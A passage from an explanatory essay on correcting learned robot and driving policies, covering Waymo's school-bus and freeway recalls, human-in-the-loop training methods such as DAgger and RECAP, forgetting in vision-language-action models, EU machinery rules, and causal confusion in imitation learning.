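2. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people at a distance supply information or advice to driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
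3. Another passenger car passed the bus.
4. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

This sequence differs from the one in Waymo's recall report, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to make way for a priority vehicle. The November change of priorities may have worked as intended and still made no difference, since a rule about buses with active signals doesn't apply when the system treats the signals as off.

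The account also does not explain why the worker gave the wrong answer. The picture may have been poor or late, or the worker may have misread a clear one. Better images would help in the first case and better training in the second. It is also unclear how much weight the software gives the worker's answer when the car's own sensors contradict it. If it gives too much, Waymo could make the car stay where it is whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, but some cars would then wait behind a bus that had broken down with its arm out.

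Remote workers are meant to help when the software is uncertain, but they make mistakes too. If cars requested help with 1,000 stopped buses and workers answered wrongly 1% of the time, ten answers would be wrong, and each could lead a car to drive past children. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the actual error rate. Making the software request help more often may reduce its own mistakes but increase the number made by workers.

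The NTSB is also examining an event on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370 reports that the agency has added another from 25 March. These events may have yet other causes.

### One path to the error

Waymo's causal account of the August fault was useful because it connected a group of incidents to one release, identified the components that interacted and showed engineers what to change. Engineers could test such an account by replaying a recorded encounter in simulation with the old prediction method, then with the new method but without the priority features, and finally with the new method and the features together. If the car stays stopped in the first two runs but drives on in the third, the combination caused that failure. Waymo has not published such a test, although its engineers may well have run one.

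Even a flawless result would apply only to the replayed encounters. It would establish one cause of cars passing stopped buses, but not how many others exist. The software might fail to detect the flashing lights, for example, or mistake the bus for a parked one. To rule out every other cause, engineers would need to search all possible situations, as verifiers do for the small networks in ACAS Xu. Without such a search, they need to see a very low failure rate over a large number of encounters with stopped buses.

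Two details in the recall report suggest that some violations had other causes from the start, so correcting the August fault would not prevent them all. Waymo's engineers were looking into "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, so the rate had probably not been zero before the August release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 24 November. Even if all 12 were from Austin, at least seven violations either had another cause or had not yet been traced to this one.

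### What "a majority of incidents" can mean

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall solved the problem. The query opened on 6 November and covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the reason, which is that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

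Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, in the document that opened the query, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. The post also stresses that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, and almost a year, including roughly 35 weeks of school, passed between then and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters, from 2.5 to 0.6. If the rate had not changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. It would therefore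 be fairly good news for Waymo if 55% came after the fix, and very bad news if 95% did.

Fleet growth can also make incident counts misleading. Waymo's driverless fleet grew from the 3,067 vehicles in the December recall to 4,488 in November 2026, though the query covers only some of them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

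Better reporting could also have raised the later count. Most of the reports come from Austin because, Koopman explains, its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. After October 2025, school staff and journalists had a reason to watch for Waymo cars, and Waymo had to answer NHTSA's questions about similar incidents. Those questions could also have uncovered more incidents from before the fix, so it is hard to say how much changes in reporting distorted the comparison.

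These possibilities would leave different traces in Waymo's records:

| Reading | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The fix did not work | Cars still drive on to clear the way for priority vehicles, about as often per stopped bus as before |
| The fix worked, but other causes remain | That behaviour has disappeared, but cars pass buses for other reasons |
| The cars met more buses | The count has risen, but the rate per stopped bus has not |
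| People reported more of the incidents | Outside reports have risen, but the rate in Waymo's own records has not |

More than one of these explanations may be true. To tell them apart, NHTSA needs three figures for each version of the software: how many stopped buses with active signals the cars met, how many they passed, and how many of those they passed for the reason Waymo gave. Waymo probably has much of this information, since its monitoring picked up the event of 22 September. Incidents per million miles would be a poor substitute because many of those miles are driven at night, at weekends or during school holidays.

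The 12 January event is a good reason to think that other causes remained, but a single event can't show what share of the later incidents those causes account for.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo responded to the query by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If this is correct, chance is not a plausible explanation for the lack of citations, because at the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 27 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November.

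But citations are an incomplete measure. Waymo's first known event did not lead to one, and a city whose buses have no cameras will miss many more events. Bot Mutiny could not check the claim independently. Citations continued for months after the hotfix, so if the problem has now gone away, the reason may be a later update. In that case, NHTSA could reasonably conclude that the recall remedy was inadequate, even if today's cars behave well.

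Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo intends to answer NHTSA's questions and favours more discussion of how recalls should work for continually updated software. This is a fair point, because a recall report describes one defect and one remedy, while the software may change several times before anyone has enough data to judge either. The query is still open and could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

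Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would also require better figures. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its cars did better than people around stopped school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they committed perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. The two claims conflict if they cover the same period and use the same measure. People also pass stopped buses, as several did on 12 January, but a lower rate than theirs would not mean that the fix had worked.

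### Restricting where and when the cars drive

Austin's school district had proposed keeping Waymo's cars off the roads while buses collect and drop off children, which would include the morning pick-up, when the 12 January event happened. This correction doesn't depend on knowing the cause, because cars that are off the roads can't pass those buses, whether through a wrong prediction or a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan. The restriction narrows the operating domain, and enforcing it takes only a clock and a school calendar. But passengers would lose the service at busy times of day.

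Waymo rejected this for school buses but used restrictions for two other hazards in 2026. The table compares the three recalls.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First response | New software | Limits on places and weather | Limits on freeway driving |
| Software remedy | Installed November 2025 | In development as of May 2026 | Installed June 2026 |
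| What followed | More incidents and a recall query | Service pauses over flooded streets | More incidents and a second recall |

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It called this an interim remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to amend its report to describe a final one.

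A restriction like this works only as well as the forecast of which roads may flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Those pauses covered much more than the original restriction, which applied only to faster roads.

The freeway recall lets us compare restricting the cars with repairing them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

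Waymo attributed these events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. The first cause resembles the school bus fault, because in both cases a reason to keep moving outranked a reason to stop or stay out. To address both possible causes, Waymo installed software between 16 and 29 June that recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. It also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that has entered a work zone. This may help, though it relies on the same kind of assistance that failed in Austin. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

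The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a news item summarising Waymo's later filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

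On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the remedy is still in development and that the cars will stay off freeways until it is ready.

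The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May in which an officer had signalled a Waymo car to stop. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. Like the cars at the school buses, it stopped correctly but did not stay stopped until it had permission to go. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November. If separate components handle buses and officers, correcting one does not correct the other, even though a person would see the same rule in both.

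California will lift its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. CBS News does not report a maximum error rate or a minimum number of encounters for that evidence. The ban keeps cars in driverless service out of closed freeway lanes, but it also keeps Waymo from observing how they would behave there alone. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over near a row of cones, the test doesn't show whether the car would have stopped by itself.

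## Teaching a robot through human corrections

When a specialist takes over from a self-driving car, the recording shows what a person did when the software was handling a situation badly. Engineers can train on such recordings without finding the faulty weights or writing a new rule. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this with robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting VLA and the training method, RECAP, which combines human takeovers with demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

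### How small errors compound

A policy that only copies demonstrations learns nothing about recovering from mistakes its teacher never made. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much this can cost. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy $\pi$ disagrees with its teacher $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the teacher visited. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

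$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\epsilon T^2.$$

The policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps. That mistake may take the robot somewhere that no demonstration covered, and the policy may then go wrong on every remaining step, for as many as $T$ mistakes in total. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the policy can make as many as 100 extra mistakes, which means failing at every step.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation", which works like this:

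1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

For the best policy that this produces, the limit is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,\epsilon T+\text{a constant}.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can recover at once, $u$ is about 1, and the term that was 100 for plain imitation is now 1. But if the arm has dropped a glass, no teacher can undo the damage. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

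The two values of $\epsilon$ are also error rates in different situations. For plain imitation, the situations are those the teacher encounters, and for DAgger they are those the policies reach during training, which may well be harder. So 100 and 1 are worst cases under different conditions, and they don't imply that DAgger will make a robot a hundred times better.

But quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task in which each output depends on the previous one, so a policy that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong until a second error corrects it. With $\epsilon=0.01$, their formula for this task gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one for a policy that always received the correct previous output.

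### From DAgger to learning on the job

DAgger is demanding for a human teacher. In its simplest form, the policy drives while a person turns a steering wheel that doesn't control the car, and a computer records how the person would have steered. In other versions, control switches at random between the person and the policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds. When this feedback is missing or partial, drivers may perceive a lag and overcorrect, and the policy then learns from their bad steering.

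In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. The computer adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the dataset. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They began with 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag made the driver's corrections worse.

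They also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy was in a situation it could not handle. The policy consisted of several networks, and the difference between their outputs served as a measure of uncertainty. The computer recorded this uncertainty whenever the driver took over, and the average of the last quarter of the recorded values became the warning threshold.

Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced, applies the idea to robot arms that are already at work. A person watches and takes over when necessary, so the job gets done, while the recordings go into training the next version. Sirius stores the whole run, including the robot's own actions, and trains the policy to maximise

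$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $w$ is the weight given to action $a$ in state $s$. Takeovers get a high weight because they come from situations where the robot needed help. The robot's actions just before a takeover get a low one, since the person presumably stepped in because of them. On two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius improved success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware over the best earlier methods.

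*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which the robot does more than copy a person. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and changes its policy to earn more reward. The system stores a person's takeovers with the demonstrations and uses them to help the robot find successful behaviour. The paper reports that HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours.

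| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Data recorded | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody, or a random draw | The teacher's action in every situation reached | Copied together with all earlier data |
| HG-DAgger | The person | The person's actions during recovery | Copied together with all earlier data |
| Sirius | The person | The whole run, marked by who was acting | Copied with different weights |
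| HIL-SERL | The person | Takeovers and the robot's own attempts | Reinforcement learning |
| RECAP | The person, in some of the runs | The whole run and whether it succeeded | Copied with a label for good or bad actions |

### How RECAP learns from good and bad actions

RECAP starts with a policy and a second network, the value function, that have both trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The value function estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. Training for a particular task then goes like this:

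1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. In some runs, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. People mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task.
4. Use it to label each action as good or bad. Actions from a person's takeover always count as good.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input in words: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
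6. Repeat from step 2 if necessary.

When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that was paired with that label in training. It can therefore learn from failed runs without imitating them.

The labels come from a very simple reward. Each step costs 1, success ends the run at no further cost, and failure incurs a large penalty. The value $V(o_t)$ of what the robot observes at step $t$ is then roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than expected over the next $N$ steps:

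$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Amin and colleagues use $N=50$ when training for a specific task. Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps. If it predicts 330 more after the next 50, then $A=-50-330+400=20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 500, then $A=-50-500+400=-150$. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions from the robot's latest runs count as good. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded but worked slowly, they counted only about 10% as good.

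The value function is meant to find mistakes whose consequences appear later. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled coffee holder of an espresso machine, at the wrong angle and then fails to insert it. If the value function was trained on enough such runs, its estimate should already worsen at the grasp, where the robot made the mistake.

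Physical Intelligence plots these estimates alongside the video of a run, which gives engineers a rough explanation. A sudden drop shows which part of the video to examine, but not which feature of the image misled the policy. The estimate also comes from a learned network, which may itself be wrong. If an engineer suspects the grasp, repeating the run with a better one would test whether it caused the failure.

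### What the arms learned to do

People judged each run on several aspects of quality, and Amin and colleagues combined these judgments into a verdict of success or failure. They also measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. Their main baseline was the same VLA, fine-tuned on demonstrations but not yet trained on its own runs.

| Task | Definition of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
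| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds; success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
| Double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, with no spill or dropped portafilter | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
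| Cardboard boxes | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Throughput first fell, then doubled after the second round; about 90% success in folding and in labelling |
| One orange T-shirt | Folded with the collar up within 200 seconds | 97% success after two rounds |

These are substantial gains on long, awkward tasks. Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and used its robot arms to assemble boxes in a factory. Two other training methods, advantage-weighted regression and a version of proximal policy optimisation, did much worse on the T-shirts and shorts when given the same data.

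It is unclear how much the robot improved at making espresso, though. In its announcement, the company claims that training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the success rate. Since the final rate was above 90%, the starting rate would have been below 50%, and failures would have dropped at least fivefold. According to the paper, failures roughly halved, which would put the starting rate at around 80% or more. The two statements may use different baselines, but both attribute the gain to adding the robot's own experience.

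It is also hard to tell how much the human corrections contributed. The box task used 600 runs without takeovers and 360 with them in each round, but the robot also improved on T-shirts and shorts, and on the orange T-shirt, in rounds without any corrections. The comparisons show that the whole procedure works and makes better use of the data than the two rival methods, but not how well the robot would have done on the box task without takeovers.

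Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role. They expect takeovers to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and practice to improve speed and finer details. They also say the system still needs people to judge runs, make corrections and reset the scene.

### Newer methods and the people who still watch

Watching a robot all day takes a lot of a person's time, so researchers have tried having the robot request help. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which requests a takeover when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it can do so. Sirius-Fleet requests help across a group of robots when it predicts failure, and relaxes its thresholds as the robots' policies improve. Such a system has to request help early enough for the person to prevent the failure, but rarely enough to save work.

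*ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with shared control of several robots. Over two rounds of fine-tuning, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it rewinds the robot after a detected failure, which meant it needed more intervention than Sirius at the start.

Methods from 2026 mostly refine earlier techniques. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot in shops and still labels every human correction as good. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the actions near a person's correction to shape the robot's estimates of which actions are valuable. It starts with 20 demonstrations per task and is compared on five real tasks with methods including the older HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent work in this line for making reinforcement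 learning learn the entire task instead of separate stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the camera sees.

Commercial use also still involves people. In a February 2026 article by Physical Intelligence, a partner company writes that π0.6, the model on which π\*0.6 builds, has led to higher throughput and less fatigue for its "remote intervention team".

### Why a correction can miss the error

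A person has to notice a problem before taking over. If an arm moves at 30 centimetres per second and the operator needs a second to react, the arm travels 30 centimetres before the correction begins. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable for tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly enough.

Late corrections can also make a robot good at recovering from a mistake without teaching it to avoid the mistake. In the portafilter example, an operator who takes over during the failed insertion shows the robot how to recover from a bad grasp. HG-DAgger would record only that recovery. Sirius would also give less weight to the moments before the takeover, but a grasp 20 seconds earlier might fall outside that period, so the robot could keep making bad grasps. RECAP's value function is a sensible way to address this problem if its estimates are right.

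Teachers also correct robots differently. If a glass stands between the arm and the plate, one operator may steer to the left of it and another to the right. A simple network trained to minimise the average squared error may learn to steer between the two, straight into the glass. Newer policies such as π\*0.6 can represent several possible movements and choose one, so they should avoid this failure. They can still learn from a clumsy correction, though. RECAP labels all expert corrections as good, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But they also acknowledge that even experts don't correct consistently, which puts that assumption in doubt.

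Rare errors produce very few examples. An error that occurs once in 200 runs would occur about twice in 360 runs, with a 16% chance of not occurring at all. The shortage grows as the robot improves. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer corrections in their last round because the policy had learned to avoid most unsafe situations. Sirius can give two recorded corrections a large weight, but this adds no information about how the same error looks with another object or in different light.

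Like demonstrations, corrections can fit more than one rule, so the policy may learn a narrower one than the operator intended. If an operator corrects the arm ten times because it misses a plate at the left edge of the table, and the plate is blue each time, "reach further left when the plate is blue" fits all ten corrections. The 97% success rate with the orange T-shirt could also come from a narrow rule, because Amin and colleagues used a single shirt and started each run with it lying flat in a position that often caused failure. They showed that RECAP can remove a specific error with 1,200 runs, but they didn't test whether the same training would keep the collar up on a striped shirt.

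Unlike the constrained repair of the prosthetic ankle's network, retraining doesn't even guarantee the right action in the situations that the operator corrected.

### How much a retrained robot forgets

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network learns something new and loses much of what it could do before. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how serious this is for VLAs.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on real robot arms, one task after another. They used five tasks for a single arm and five for two arms, such as stacking objects and folding clothes, and scored each from 0 to 100. After training on the fifth single-arm task, the robot's average score on the first four had fallen from about 99 to 18. It scored 0 on the second task, which it had previously mastered.

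*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports much better results on the simulated LIBERO tasks. But this resistance depends on experience replay, which mixes some stored old examples into the new training data. The table shows the average change on earlier tasks, in points out of 100, for both papers. With replay, the networks had access to about a fifth of the old data.

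| Policy and tasks | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real, one arm | −81.0 | +1.5 |
| π0.5, real, two arms | −68.6 | +1.9 |
| π0, simulated object handling | −69.6 | +0.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, simulated object handling | −75.2 | −0.4 |

The first two rows compare scores right after learning a task with those at the end, while the last two average over all later stages, so the amounts of forgetting aren't strictly comparable. In both papers, though, VLAs forget most of their earlier skills if engineers train them only on new data, and almost none if the training also includes enough old data.

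Large-scale pretraining reduces forgetting when the store of old examples is small. In the simulated tests with 2% of the old data, the two VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while smaller networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Zhu and colleagues found almost no forgetting with 2%, but the old examples also have to appear often enough during training. When only 5% of training batches came from the store, the average loss was 21 points.

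Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting. The tasks resemble each other, some may already have been in the pretraining data, and researchers often calculate the scaling of the robot's movements from all the tasks in advance, which would be impossible in real use. These are good reasons to prefer the real-world test, although it led to much the same conclusion here.

Forgotten skills may also be easier to recover than the scores suggest. In the simulated tests, brief further training on an old task restored performance, so the network had probably kept much of what it had learned. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) suggests that a key cause of forgetting is damage to the relations a network has learned between different kinds of input, such as images and words. If so, engineers could try to protect those relations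 during retraining, and the paper's method does reduce forgetting on LIBERO. Engineers still have to notice that a skill has been lost, and detecting a moderate drop can take hundreds of runs per task.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Several earlier studies found that it caused less forgetting than training on examples, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with both. That test used models that answer questions about images, so it is only indirect evidence about robots.

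RECAP avoids part of the problem. In each round, Amin and colleagues return to the pretrained weights and retrain on all the data collected for the task, which they found helps keep the policy from drifting. This protects what the robot learned about that task in earlier rounds. But the resulting policy is specialized for one task, and nobody can tell from its laundry scores whether it can still make coffee.

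The forgetting experiments involved whole new tasks, so they probably overstate how much a robot forgets when it learns a few corrections to a task it already knows. Retraining only on those corrections still risks some forgetting, so engineers need to keep old demonstrations for training and old tasks for testing. A customer who corrects a robot at home or in a factory may not have these, though the manufacturer might.

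### Learning after the robot is sold

A robot that learns after its sale also raises legal questions in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on machinery replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, it binds every member state without further national legislation.

The Regulation is strictest where a learned system protects people. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess six categories of machinery before sale. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. These two categories would likely cover a network that stops an arm when it recognises a hand nearby, but probably not one that only folds shirts while a conventional light barrier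 stops the arm whenever somebody comes close.

The boundary is uncertain because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume. So a manufacturer should not assume that a safety network is exempt just because its weights no longer change after the sale.

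For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the Regulation sets three requirements that matter here:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the decisions of software that ensures a safety function, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

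CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, adds in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the risk assessment has to consider how such a machine will behave after it reaches the market. The Regulation also requires a log of later versions of the safety software, kept for five years after each upload. This would help investigators connect an accident with a particular version. But the requirement that a machine can be corrected doesn't specify how many test runs are enough to show that a correction worked.

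Changes after the sale can shift responsibility to whoever makes them. Taylor Wessing's *new rules for machinery products* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that a person who carries out a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's obligations, such as a new conformity assessment. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that the Regulation introduces a definition of the term, partly because technology can change after it has gone to market. A modification is substantial if all of these conditions hold:

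1. It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service, by physical or digital means.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

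Suppose a factory retrains an arm on its operators' corrections, and the arm now swings faster and further than the manufacturer planned. If the factory has to install another protective device and alter the safety controls to match, the retraining probably counts as a substantial modification. If the arm only loses its ability to fold towels, the retraining probably doesn't count, even though the factory paid for that ability. A change that makes the arm's movements dangerous may also fall outside the definition if it doesn't require additional protection of the listed kinds.

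Learning also falls outside the definition if the manufacturer planned it from the start, even when it changes every weight in the network. The manufacturer then has to allow for that learning in the original risk assessment, before anyone knows which corrections customers will make. A safety filter with fixed limits on the robot's speed and the space it can move in would make that assessment much easier.

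## A driving policy that followed the wrong cue, and whether explanations expose such errors

A robot that learns from people can copy their actions accurately while relying on the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the lamp is lit, although the lamp is an effect of braking.

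The two networks are hypothetical. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used simpler tasks and added a misleading input on purpose.

### Why the policy predicts well and drives badly

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The lamp comes on one image after the driver presses the pedal and goes out one image after the driver releases it. The rule "brake when the lamp is lit" is wrong for two of the 600 images in each minute, the first image during braking and the first image after it, so its accuracy is 99.7%. A policy that relies on detecting pedestrians has to recognise them in all kinds of clothing and light, and may well be less accurate.

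Testing on recordings held back from training doesn't expose the error, because the lamp and the pedal go together in those too. But in the car, the policy controls the pedal. The lamp is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake and the lamp stays off. The rule got only two images wrong, those in which the driver decided to start or stop braking.

In the language of causal inference, the recordings show how often the driver brakes when the lamp is lit, but a robust policy depends on what the driver would do if somebody switched the lamp on by hand. Causal theorists write this intervention as $do(\cdot)$. With the numbers above,

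$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{lamp lit})=\tfrac{29}{30}\approx97\%,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{lamp lit}))=\tfrac{30}{600}=5\%.$$

The second figure is just the share of time that the driver spends braking anyway.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. With this information, policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held back from training but played worse.

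They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as input and the other did not.

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The results fit that explanation, but the collision counts have wide margins (6.49 ± 5.72 for the first policy), and the original experimenters had not attributed the difference to causal confusion.

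### Choosing between candidate causes

Engineers might hope to find the false cue by analysing the recordings. On MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the expert's action. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the misleading input shared 0.65. A standard method then asks how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, since the previous state and action largely determine them. The recordings alone could not separate the causes from the false cue, so de Haan and colleagues turned to interventions:

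1. Describe each scene by separate variables, such as the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the lamp.
2. Write each hypothesis about what the expert uses as a list $G$ of ones and zeros. Here $(1,1,0)$ means that the expert uses the pedestrian and the speed but ignores the lamp. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ hypotheses.
3. Train one network to imitate the expert under all of them. For each example, draw $G$ at random and set the excluded variables to zero. The network also receives $G$, so that it can distinguish a hidden variable from a real zero:
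$$\pi_G(X)=f([X\odot G,\;G])$$
4. Choose a $G$, let the robot act on it for one complete run, and record the total reward $R_G$.
5. Fit a weight for each variable to the rewards so far, $R_G\approx w^\top G+b$. Choose the next $G$ with probability proportional to $e^{w^\top G}$, and return to step 4.

Runs in which the network receives the lamp as an input tend to go badly, so the lamp's weight falls and the search moves towards policies that don't use it. The 30 variables used to describe Pong give about a billion hypotheses, but step 5 has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant. This simplification assumes that each variable contributes to the reward independently of the others.

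Another version uses an expert instead of the reward. The computer collects the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, the expert supplies the right action for each, and the computer gives more weight to the hypotheses that match those actions.

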